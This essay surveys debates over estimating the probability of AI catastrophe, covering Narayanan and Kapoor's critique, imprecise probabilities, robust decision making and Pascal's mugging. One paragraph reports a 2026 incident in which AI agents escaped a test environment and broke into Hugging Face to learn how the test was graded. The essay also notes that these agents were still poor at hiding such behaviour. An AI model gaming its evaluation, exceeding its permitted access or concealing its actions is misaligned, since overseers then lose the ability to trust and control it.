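Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most published estimates are too high, partly because of who chooses to make them. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, which gives them good reason to think the change could be terrible. They add that in the smaller community that works on AI safety, stating a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. Forecasters are not neutral either, since many belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about extinction.

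A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 of 1,000 computing graduates think AI is likely to end in catastrophe. If half of those 100 and one in twenty of the other 900 go to work on AI safety, the field gains 50 people who expect catastrophe and 45 who don't. A survey of the field would find that most members expect catastrophe, although only a tenth of the graduates did and nobody changed their mind.

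Debate and new evidence might correct such a bias, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that they have. Few participants changed their minds during the XPT, even though they could earn money by persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that extend well beyond AI. With so little evidence to change their minds, forecasters may keep the beliefs they started with.

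However, selection doesn't show that a belief is false. Seismologists probably worry about earthquakes more than other people do, partly because worried people take up the subject and partly because of what seismologists learn about earthquakes. A survey can't separate the two causes.

Narayanan and Kapoor also blame the way tournaments score forecasts. They say the logarithmic rule penalizes missed disasters so heavily that it is rational for a forecaster to report a figure near the top of her range. Suppose she thinks the right probability is equally likely to be 1 in 10, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. The middle value is 1 in 10,000, but a proper scoring rule rewards her for reporting the average, about 3.3%. They suggest the middle value may be closer to what we mean by her true belief.

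But the average is the right probability for her to use, given what she believes, so this is not really inflation. If she faced three million such situations, a million of each kind, she should expect about 100,101 catastrophes, or 3.3% of the total. The weakness of the average is that it depends almost entirely on the weight she gives the most alarming possibility. If she gave the 1-in-10 figure a weight of one thirtieth instead of one third, the average would fall to about 0.3%.

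Estimates may also be too low, for several reasons. People who think advanced AI could kill everyone may refuse to help build it, which leaves AI companies with staff who worry less. Prospect reports that Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 because he thought the company was gambling with people's lives. Those who stay have salaries and shares that depend on further development. Outside the companies, researchers may keep quiet about a high estimate for fear of sounding like cranks. Forecasters who practise on short-run questions learn that dramatic change seldom comes by the deadline, which could mislead them about a new technology.

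Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons for underestimation, but find them less persuasive and leave them out. Nobody has measured either bias, so nobody knows whether the published figures are too high or too low overall.

### Doubt in both directions

Some people who reject high estimates are confident that the risk is tiny. Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that he would rank extinction by AI with the possibility of aliens landing tomorrow. Like the people who give high estimates, he lacks a reference class, a theory and a record of forecasting such events. If these gaps make an estimate of 10% unreliable, they also make an estimate of one in a million unreliable.

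Narayanan and Kapoor are more careful. They don't claim to know that the risk is negligible, and they advise governments to choose policies that would do some good even if it is. But they also tell governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. That is a judgement about probabilities too, and it has no better reference class than the ones they criticize. They sometimes use numbers themselves. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, they replied that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies a limit of around 0.015%.

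They defend the unequal treatment by placing the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. High estimates of risk are used to argue for limiting people's freedom, so those who offer them must show that they are sound. Low estimates would need the same scrutiny if anyone used them to justify restrictions. They developed this idea in May 2026 in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They accept precaution in some cases, but ask for a stronger justification when a measure targets harms that have not yet occurred, burdens people who would not cause them, or bypasses the normal process of making law. They cite encryption as a warning. The US government restricted its export and investigated a programmer who had released encryption software, because it feared helping criminals. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption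 went on to make online banking possible.

Advocates of precaution reply that waiting for proof is dangerous when the harm is irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late. In other industries, companies already bear the burden of proof. Drug companies, for example, must show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. In 1960 Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because its makers had not shown that it was safe. Elsewhere, the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

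Encryption and thalidomide are single cases, each chosen to suit an argument. Drug companies can also run trials, whereas no trial could show that a future AI system will never cause a catastrophe. Whether developers must prove safety or critics must prove danger, the side with the burden of proof will probably fail, at least until it is too late, so the choice of who bears it settles most of the argument in advance. That choice should depend on how bad and how likely each kind of mistake would be, which requires the probabilities that Narayanan and Kapoor hoped to do without.

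This dispute has already affected legislation. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that he and several members of Congress objected that the bill dealt with future risks without empirical evidence, and it places Narayanan and Kapoor's rejection of risk estimates in the same tradition. Lawyers at LawAI, a research institute, prefer to keep the government's options open. They don't give a percentage, but they assume a "real possibility" that AI will transform society within ten years, which implies a probability high enough to matter. Their only other assumption is deep uncertainty about what would follow.

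### Probability and confidence

Governments already act on probabilities that come from judgement. In 2011 President Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. His advisers' estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there ranged from about 30% to 95%. Obama called it a coin toss and ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there. Defence ministries also plan for nuclear war, although they can't calculate its probability from past nuclear wars.

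These cases show that a government can reasonably act without a reference class or a tested theory, but not that it should act on every probability based on judgement. Obama's advisers disagreed about how to interpret surveillance of a particular house, and within hours of the raid they knew who was right. The decision was secret, so nobody justified it to the public beforehand. If Narayanan and Kapoor's principle covered all uses of state power, much national security policy would violate it. But they apply it to restrictions on citizens' freedom, where the case for it is stronger.

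Jeffrey Friedman, who led the Good Judgment study, and the economist Richard Zeckhauser distinguish a probability from the confidence behind it, which is a better way to describe what is wrong with p(doom). An engineer who has spent a week inspecting a dam may put the chance that it fails this winter at 10%, and a passer-by may guess the same. Someone who had only one of these estimates and had to decide at once whether to evacuate the valley would act the same way on either. If the decision could wait a few days, the passer-by's estimate would be a reason to send for an engineer, while the engineer's would be a reason to start repairs.

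Friedman and Zeckhauser say that confidence in a probability estimate depends on how good the evidence is, how widely reasonable people differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor cite their work and think that forecasts of AI catastrophe rest on weak evidence and that reasonable people disagree widely about them. Both points are hard to dispute. But low confidence in an estimate of 10% doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. It is a reason to report the estimate with its weaknesses, pay for research, and prefer measures that a government can reverse.

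It is less clear how far new information could change the estimates, and Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have changed their position on this. In 2024 they thought there was little evidence that could shift anyone's view. A year later, their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute, compared catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers never intended, with the asteroid YR4. Early in 2025 astronomers gave YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor call such risks speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that researchers could find out whether it is. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because further research cannot settle its probability.

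The comparison supports more research but not treating the risk as small in the meantime. Astronomers took the 2% seriously until they had better measurements. They also knew when YR4 would arrive and that they would have years to observe it, whereas nobody can promise that misalignment research will finish before someone builds a dangerous system.

### What the two authors have said since

*AI as Normal Technology* repeats the 2024 argument and adds that the other parts of a cost-benefit calculation are just as uncertain, because nobody can reliably measure what society would lose by restricting AI or tell whether restrictions would make catastrophe more or less likely. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. They want governments to fund research on risks, build early warning systems, protect whistleblowers and require companies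 to report accidents. These measures should help whether AI turns out to be ordinary or extraordinary.

They also recommend, more cautiously, encouraging competition and the release of open models. They admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and advise governments to be ready to change course. This policy does depend on how likely such a system is, because spreading power more widely can justify the danger to someone who thinks the system improbable but not to someone who puts its probability at 50%.

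Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on a reference class when they expect AI to develop gradually. They openly assume that AI is similar enough to earlier technologies to spread in much the same way. *AI is not normal technology* objects that AI need not resemble those technologies even if its effects arrive gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, so the claim is modest in that respect. But calling AI normal makes a sudden loss of control look unlikely, which is a judgement about the probability of catastrophe even without a percentage.

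In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, got onto the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want more investment in methods of controlling agents.

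Narayanan and Kapoor think other parts of their view have held up. The agents' behaviour was discovered while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from able to do serious harm, as one would expect if dangers grow gradually. People who fear a sudden loss of control can reply that the agents they worry about most would be good at hiding their behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor haven't withdrawn their argument about probabilities, and they still call it foundational in *At a glance*, the list of their main essays on their website.

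Yet on cyberattacks, Kapoor and Narayanan now reason much as their opponents do. They say they can't be certain that AI will give attackers the advantage, but they call for urgent action because AI might soon make large-scale attacks possible. They can point to actual incidents, which nobody can do for extinction, and most of their proposals would be useful even if the attacks never came. Still, they are asking governments to act on a judgement about something that has not happened, and an official with a limited budget will want to know how likely they think it is.

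## The case for ranges and for choices that hold up across them

An adviser could answer that official with a range, such as "between 1% and 20%". Supporters of imprecise probability argue that a range may be the most accurate answer the evidence allows, though many people would think it unfinished. They add that a government can often find a policy that does tolerably well whichever probability in the range it uses.

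### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a pair of choices that many sensible people make and that no single set of probabilities can fit. An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Before drawing one marble, a player bets on either red or blue, and she wins £100 if she is right. She then chooses between two other bets on the same draw, "red or yellow" and "blue or yellow".

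Many people prefer red to blue and "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow". In both cases they take the bet whose chances they know, 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for "blue or yellow". Suppose a player with these preferences has definite probabilities r, b and y for the three colours and maximizes expected value. If she prefers red to blue, then r > b. If she prefers "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow", then b + y > r + y, and so b > r. No probabilities satisfy both conditions.

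Many experiments have found the pattern, though some found it less often than economists expected, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). Its meaning is also disputed. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people are applying a habit from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet on a mysterious urn may well have rigged it. A player with that suspicion can make Ellsberg's choices and still have a single probability for everything. But Ellsberg's choices also appeal to people who trust the person running the game, because they see a difference between knowing that a chance is one in three and having no idea what it is.

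### Sets of probabilities and rules for using them

An imprecise probability represents a belief with a set of probability functions. Each function assigns a definite number to every event and obeys the usual rules of probability. For the urn, the set contains every function that gives red 1/3 and divides the other 2/3 between blue and yellow, so the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3. Philosophers often compare such a set to a committee whose members each have precise opinions. When evidence arrives, each member updates by Bayes' rule.

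The range for one event is only a summary of the set. The probabilities of blue and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but the ranges alone don't show that the two add up to 2/3 in every member of the set.

A person with a set of probabilities may be unable to compare two options, which is different from being indifferent between them. If she is indifferent between two bets, adding a penny to one bet's prize will make her prefer that bet, but if she can't compare them, the penny may make no difference.

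The set doesn't tell her what to do when its members favour different acts, so she also needs a decision rule. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maximin expected utility. (Utility is the value of an outcome to the person choosing.) For each act a, she calculates the expected utility under every function p in her set P and notes the lowest result. She then chooses the act whose lowest result is highest:

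choose a to maximize min E_p[u(a)], with the minimum taken over all p in P

In the urn example, a bet on blue is worth £0 at worst, and a bet on red is worth £33. A bet on "red or yellow" is worth £33 at worst, while a bet on "blue or yellow" is always worth £67. A player who follows the rule therefore makes the choices Ellsberg described.

Another rule, maximality, is much more permissive. It excludes an act only if some other act has a higher expected value under every probability function in the set. Some of these functions make blue more likely than red and others make it less likely, so the player may bet on either. The philosopher Katie Steele, in *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from “risk-averse” preferences* (2007), accepts that a set of probabilities can make Ellsberg's choices permissible, but argues that this can't by itself explain why people definitely prefer them. That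 requires something more, such as the caution in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule.

Minimax regret does not use probabilities. The regret of an act is the gap between its result and the best result that any available act would have produced in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the act whose largest possible regret is smallest. Finally, robust satisficing means choosing an act that is good enough across as much of the range as possible. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that meets some standard instead of searching for the best one.

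### Three policies for AI

An example with invented losses shows how these rules work. AI turns out to be dangerous with probability p and benign otherwise. A government can do nothing, require moderate safeguards or halt development.

| Policy | Loss if dangerous | Loss if benign | Expected loss | Regret if dangerous | Regret if benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 100p | 95 | 0 |
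| Moderate safeguards | 40 | 2 | 2 + 38p | 35 | 2 |
| Halt | 5 | 45 | 45 − 40p | 0 | 45 |

Doing nothing and requiring safeguards have the same expected loss when 100p = 2 + 38p, which gives p = 2/62, or about 3%. Safeguards and a halt have the same expected loss when 2 + 38p = 45 − 40p, which gives p = 43/78, or about 55%. Safeguards have the lowest expected loss for every probability in between. Two ministers who put the danger at 5% and 50% should therefore vote for the same policy, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

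Minimax regret also favours safeguards, whose largest regret is 35, compared with 45 for a halt and 95 for doing nothing. If the government's range for p is 1% to 20%, the worst expected losses are 20 for doing nothing, 9.6 for safeguards and 44.6 for a halt, so maximin expected utility also favours safeguards. Maximality excludes the halt but permits doing nothing, because it is better than safeguards when p is below 3%.

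This agreement depends on the losses. If safeguards worked less well, so that their loss if AI is dangerous was 60 instead of 40, their largest regret would rise to 55 and minimax regret would favour the halt. It would do so even if everyone agreed that the chance of danger was 1 in 10,000. At that probability, a halt has an expected loss of about 45, safeguards about 2 and doing nothing 0.01. The government would accept an almost certain loss of 45 because minimax regret takes no account of how unlikely the danger is. Under maximin expected utility, with any range of probabilities close to 1 in 10,000, the government would do nothing.

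A government that refuses to estimate p can therefore make a very serious mistake that a rough range would often prevent.

### Robust decision making

Real policy problems usually involve more than two possible futures, and the government has no ready-made table of losses. Robust decision making is a procedure for such cases. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a book from RAND, an American research organisation. Lempert's *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019) describes the aim as using computers to make better decisions under deep uncertainty, rather than better predictions.

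The British Society for the Philosophy of Science's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* gives the example of a town planning a flood wall. Using the procedure, planners would simulate each design in many possible futures to see where it performs badly. They use what they learn to invent new designs, or to look more closely at the futures in which the designs differ most. They then repeat the simulations until they understand the main options and what the town would give up by choosing each one.

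David Robalino and Lempert applied the method to climate policy in 2000, in a study that the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad (2022) describe in *Tough enough?*. Robalino and Lempert wanted to know whether governments should add subsidies for energy-saving technology to a carbon tax. They built a model of an economy in which many different people decide how much energy to use, and compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two. Data and theory narrowed some of the model's inputs to a range but not to a single value, so a search algorithm picked out 1,611 combinations of inputs to represent the plausible futures. The researchers varied the five inputs that mattered most to the choice of policy.

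Robalino and Lempert measured each policy's regret in each future. The combination could do better than the tax alone if people had different preferences and either the technology offered large economies of scale or people learned about it by adopting it. They also calculated which policy was better under different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that departs from textbook assumptions. The combination was better when both probabilities were moderate or high. A minister who disagreed with their assumptions could therefore see which ones she would have to change to reach a different decision.

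Several writers have proposed similar methods for AI. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that governments draw up a broad set of AI scenarios and list the capabilities each would require, as the US Federal Emergency Management Agency already does for other disasters. No government could afford them all, so the paper recommends favouring capabilities that are useful in many futures and cheap protection against the worst ones. It suggests using robust decision making to choose, and reviewing the choices whenever events reach signposts agreed in advance. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) calls for regulators who can act early, change course quickly and set risk thresholds suited to complex systems. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes shared software that AI governance researchers could use to test policies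 in thousands of scenarios.

These are plans for analysis, and carrying them out will be harder than it was for carbon taxes. Robalino and Lempert could draw on economic theory and past data about energy prices. An AI model would need equations for how safeguards affect the chance of losing control of a system, and nobody knows how to write them. If the modellers assume in every scenario that safeguards work fairly well, safeguards will look robust however many scenarios they run.

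There is also little evidence that the method leads to better long-term decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad note that its inventors want to test it empirically, but it is too new for anyone to have observed the long-run effects of policies chosen with its help. Existing studies examine how people use the tools and what users think of them.

### Good enough across most of the range

Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing makes sense as a principle. They challenge advice like that of the philosopher John Broome, who tells governments facing climate change to make their best guess at the probabilities and maximize expected value. The policy that is best under the guessed probabilities may be disastrous under others that fit the evidence equally well.

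They criticise maximin expected utility for a different reason. The rule judges each policy only by its most pessimistic probability function. Suppose two carbon taxes do equally well at the extremes of the range, but one does much better in the middle. The rule ranks them equally, and it would favour the tax that does worse nearly everywhere else if that tax had a tiny advantage at the pessimistic extreme.

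Robust satisficing takes the middle of the range into account. If the government in the three-policy example can tolerate an expected loss of 10, the rule favours safeguards because they are acceptable for every p from 1% to 20%. Doing nothing is acceptable only up to 10%, and a halt is never acceptable.

But saying that a policy is acceptable across "more" of the range requires measuring its parts, which looks like giving each part a probability. If the government gives equal weight to every p between 1% and 20%, the average is 10.5%. Savage pointed out that anyone who assigns probabilities to the possible probabilities can average them this way, and so has a single probability after all.

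Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the averaging makes sense if exactly one probability in the range is correct and the government doesn't know which. If the evidence supports no single probability, they argue, none is correct, and the weights only measure how much of the committee supports a policy. They are unsure how persuasive this is, partly because writers on deep uncertainty often speak of "unknown" probabilities, as if there were a correct one to find. The reply fails when analysts count futures instead of probability functions, because exactly one future will happen. An analyst who prefers the policy that succeeds in most of 1,000 simulated futures is treating those futures as roughly equally likely, so adding 500 in which AI is dangerous in effect raises p.

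They also explain why committee members should judge whether a policy is good enough instead of naming a favourite. Suppose 60% of the members favour a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40% favour a tax alone. If someone offers two versions of the subsidy and the 60% split evenly between them, the tax alone wins with 40% of the vote against 30% for each version. Under approval voting, where members vote for every option they find acceptable, most supporters of one version would also vote for the other. This matters because an official can divide almost any measure into as many versions as she likes.

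The advantage disappears if "good enough" means "low regret", which is how users of robust decision making usually define it. Suppose the loss under safeguards is 48 if AI is dangerous. The largest regret is 43 for safeguards and 45 for the halt, so minimax regret selects safeguards. Now someone proposes destroying every advanced computer chip, with a loss of 0 if AI is dangerous and 90 if it is benign. This raises the largest regret for safeguards to 48, so minimax regret selects the halt instead, even though it doesn't select the new proposal. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed standard that doesn't depend on which options are available. They add that a catastrophe nobody could have prevented involves no regret in this sense, however bad it is.

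Someone has to set the fixed standard, though, and the result depends on where they set it. If the government could tolerate a loss of 20 instead of 10, doing nothing would also be acceptable for every p up to 20%, and the rule would no longer distinguish it from safeguards. Mogensen and Thorstad allow people to choose between such options on other grounds. They draw no firm conclusion about the rule, and they suspect that another voting method, with no threshold, may be better than approval voting.

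### Missed profits and widening ranges

In an earlier example, a person refused two tickets on the weather and so missed a certain profit of 5p. This illustrates an objection that the Princeton philosopher Adam Elga made in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010). He imagines telling someone about two bets and then offering them to her in quick succession. Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both earns her $5 whatever the weather.

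Suppose her probability of rain is the range from 10% to 80%. For a probability p in that range, the expected value of bet A is 15 − 25p dollars, which runs from $12.50 down to −$5. For bet B it is 25p − 10 dollars, which runs from −$7.50 up to $10. Each bet has a positive expected value at some probabilities in the range and a negative one at others, so under a permissive rule she may refuse A and then refuse B. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do that, because accepting both would certainly leave her better off. A government could make the same mistake if it considered two AI measures separately, one that helps if progress is fast and one that helps if it is slow.

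She could avoid the problem by betting as if her probability were the midpoint, 45%. Elga replies that this defeats the purpose of having a range. He imagines a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. If the evidence can't justify a probability of exactly 45% that the next item is toothpaste, it can't justify paying exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is.

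Other philosophers found a rule for ranges that doesn't permit her to refuse both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in his *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. Even Gilboa and Schmeidler's cautious rule leads her to accept both if she looks ahead. She knows that if she accepts A, she will accept B too, because the two together guarantee her $5, while A alone could have an expected value of −$5. If she refuses A, she will refuse B as well and get nothing.

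In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele also defend permissive rules, arguing that Elga asks too much of rational choice over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Elga's argument, if it worked, would also show that any two goods can be compared. That seems too strong, since a person can be unable to rank two careers without being irrational. Elga's example is still a good reason for a government to judge policies together when it can.

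Ranges can also widen when evidence comes in, an effect called dilation. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, a player has no idea whether a claim is true, so her probability for it ranges from 0 to 100%. A friend who knows the answer writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, with whichever is true on the heads side. He paints over the coin so that she can't tell which side is heads. Before the toss, her probability of heads is exactly 50%. Suppose the coin lands with the claim showing. It has then landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so her probability of heads must now equal her probability for the claim, which ranges from 0 to 100%. Her range for heads would have been just as wide if the denial had been showing.

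White considers this absurd, because the person knew before looking that whatever she saw would leave her with no idea about the coin. Defenders reply that each member of the committee has reasoned correctly. A member who was 90% sure of the claim is now 90% sure of heads, and one who was 10% sure is now 10% sure. The members already disagreed about the claim, and the toss has linked the coin to that disagreement. The reply is convincing, but ranges still have a drawback. The statistician I. J. Good proved that someone with a single probability can expect free information to help her decisions, or at least not to harm them, but this is only partly true for people with ranges.

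Another objection is that the ends of a range are as arbitrary as a single number. If nobody can justify 10% for AI catastrophe, why should a range start at exactly 1%? The starting point affects the decision in the three-policy example, where maximality permits doing nothing if the range starts at 1% but requires safeguards if it starts at 4%. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed rating every probability function for reliability and using only those that are reliable enough, but someone still has to choose the cut-off.

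Someone who uses a single number has the same difficulty, since she would do nothing at 3% and require safeguards at 4%. The best defence of ranges here is that an analyst can move the ends and see whether the choice changes. If safeguards are the better choice at every probability from 4% to 50%, nobody needs to settle whether the top of the range is 20% or 30%, and analysts can concentrate on the disputed region around 3%.

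### When the range is too wide to help

Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe run from nearly 0 to 99.99%. If a government took p to be anywhere from 0.1% to 90%, each of the three policies would be best for some value in that range, and maximality would permit all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia responds to the objection that this leads to paralysis by saying that the theory was meant to represent options that people can't compare. That describes belief fairly, but an official still has to choose. She could instead use maximin expected utility, which still favours safeguards, or robust satisficing.

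More evidence won't help someone who starts with the full range from 0 to 100%. Evidence that is 99 times as probable if AI is dangerous as if it isn't raises a probability of 1% to 50%. But the full range also contains 0.01%, which rises only to about 1%, and ever smaller probabilities that end up lower still, so the updated range still runs from 0 to 100%. The same evidence narrows a range of 1% to 99% to between 50% and 99.99%. The statistician Peter Walley accepted that people can't learn if they start from total ignorance, and he thought that starting point had little practical use.

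Anthony DiGiovanni argues that some ranges are too wide to support any choice. He considers impartial altruists, who want to do whatever has the best consequences for everyone, however distant in time and space. Philosophers call such people clueless if they have no way to tell which act would have the best consequences. DiGiovanni traces cluelessness to unawareness, meaning that many possible consequences have never occurred to anyone and that people can describe others only vaguely. His essay *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) extends expected value to such cases by giving each act a range of values that covers every plausible way of filling in the missing details.

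DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026) sets out the argument in three premises. First, a person is justified in preferring one act to another on impartial grounds only if she has reason to think that an ideal version of herself, able to weigh all the consequences, would expect the preferred act to do more good. Second, she has no such reason if she understands the consequences too crudely. Third, everyone understands them too crudely. DiGiovanni models an attempt to make AI safer and finds that it does good under some reasonable estimates and harm under others. He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any act to another on impartial grounds, though people may still have other reasons to be honest or compassionate.

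A common reply is that unknown good and bad effects cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that there is no reason to expect them to balance exactly, and that each newly discovered effect changes what people should think about those still undiscovered. Others suggest using simple rules that have worked well. In *Winning isn't enough* (2024), Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that "what works" gives little guidance by itself, because a person already needs beliefs about an unfamiliar future to know which rule will work in it. DiGiovanni gives the same answer to Mogensen and Thorstad, who defended rules of thumb in earlier work.

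In June 2026 Toby Tremlett and Will Aldred announced a competition for essays on DiGiovanni's argument, with $7,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 more for an exceptional entry. Some critics reject ranges altogether. The forum post *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, which takes its title from Elga's paper, uses his bets to dismiss the whole problem. Others accept ranges but reject maximality, the rule DiGiovanni uses to compare acts. *A note against the maximality rule* considers someone whose probability that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk runs from 45% to 65%. If a helpful pause would do as much good as a harmful one would do damage, maximality gives her no reason to prefer pausing or carrying on, although three quarters of the range favours the pause. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* similarly argues that, since no sharp line separates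 plausible probabilities from implausible ones, a probability at the edge of the range shouldn't be able to block a choice.

This is a good objection to maximality, but it doesn't help with every choice. To judge how much of the range favours a pause, we need a way to measure the range, which is the problem Mogensen and Thorstad faced. It is much easier to say that most of a range from 45% to 65% favours a pause than to say what most of the unimagined consequences favour.

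DiGiovanni allows that people can trust their judgement when they understand how their actions work and have succeeded consistently in similar cases. A government that cares only about its own citizens over the next thirty years has far fewer unknown consequences to consider than an impartial altruist. But Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has a theory or a track record for AI catastrophe, so the government's range for p may stay wide for a long time. The government could find out sooner what safeguards cost when nothing goes wrong. If that cost were 10 instead of 2 in the three-policy example, doing nothing would have the lowest expected loss for any p below about 14%.

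## The case for discounting tiny probabilities of enormous losses

In the three-policy example, a halt to AI development had the lowest expected loss only if the chance of danger was above about 55%. Suppose a minister counts everyone who might ever live, and therefore multiplies every loss from dangerous AI by a million. The threshold then falls to about 1 in 800,000. If she multiplies those losses by another million, it falls to about 1 in 800 billion. Some philosophers and economists think reasoning has gone wrong when such an unlikely possibility can decide a policy, and they have proposed several ways to limit its influence.

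### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven outweighs any finite sacrifice involved in living as a believer. One reply is that other gods are possible too, perhaps including one who admits only atheists to heaven, so the infinite rewards cancel out.

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007) describes a case without infinities. A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people unless you hand over five dollars. In this arrow notation for very large numbers, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes in it. 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

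In Yudkowsky's thought experiment "Pascal's mugging", a stranger threatens to kill an enormous number of people unless he is given five dollars. The threat is extremely improbable, but the number of victims can grow much faster than the improbability. On a common view, a hypothesis becomes less probable as its shortest full description gets longer. Adding an arrow to a number written in Knuth's up-arrow notation makes the description only slightly longer but the number vastly larger. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to maximize expected value would neglect everything on Earth for the sake of such possibilities, while a person would laugh at the stranger.

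In *Pascal's mugging*, a dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal resists while the offer is in money, because he finds larger promises less credible. He gives a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would bring him 100 livres and a much lower chance for 20,000. Then the mugger claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has them and would keep any promise, however generous, at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days for it. The expected return is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days in exchange for one, so Pascal hands over the wallet. His mistake may have been to give every promise the same probability. If the probability had fallen as fast as the promises grew, the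 mugger could not have made the deal attractive by promising more.

Philosophers call a willingness to make such trades fanaticism, a technical term that has nothing to do with zeal. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defines it as the view that for any probability ε above 0, however small, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that

a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain

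Anyone who maximizes expected value and sets no upper limit on value is a fanatic in this sense, since a probability ε of gaining any V greater than v/ε has a higher expected value than a certain gain of v. Similarly, a fanatic would accept a guaranteed loss of any size to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger one.

### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

In a letter of 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) defends this policy however large the outcome. Monton objects to the common argument that maximizing expected value gives the best results in the long run, because a person lives only once, and too briefly to expect extremely unlikely bets to succeed.

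Wilkinson finds this more convincing for choices about one's own life than for moral choices. How well the world goes depends on the decisions of very many people, and if enough of them take long shots, some will succeed, though "enough" can be a very large number. If all 8 billion people alive each handed Pascal's mugger their wallets a thousand times, and each deal had an independent 1-in-10-quadrillion chance of paying out, the chance that any of the deals paid out would be less than 0.1%.

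Nicholas Smith, another philosopher, argues that nobody can work out probabilities with unlimited precision, so any reasonable rule must tolerate small errors. Since people may ignore events with a probability of exactly 0, he concludes that they may also ignore events with a probability just above 0. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need its own margin of error. If people may ignore anything below some threshold ε, they may also ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything.

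A threshold also gives different answers depending on how someone divides up the possibilities. Suppose there are a thousand independent ways for AI to kill everyone, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance that at least one happens is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1000 ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1%. With 8 billion lives at stake, that is an expected loss of 8 million. Yet a government that ignores every risk below one in 100,000 would ignore all thousand. A company could make almost any danger disappear by describing it as a long list of separate scenarios.

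Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that the judgements of anyone who ignores improbable possibilities will depend on how those possibilities are divided. This applies to good outcomes too. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, someone has a 50% chance of ten more happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability low enough to ignore, so a person who listed them separately would conclude that the chance was worth nothing.

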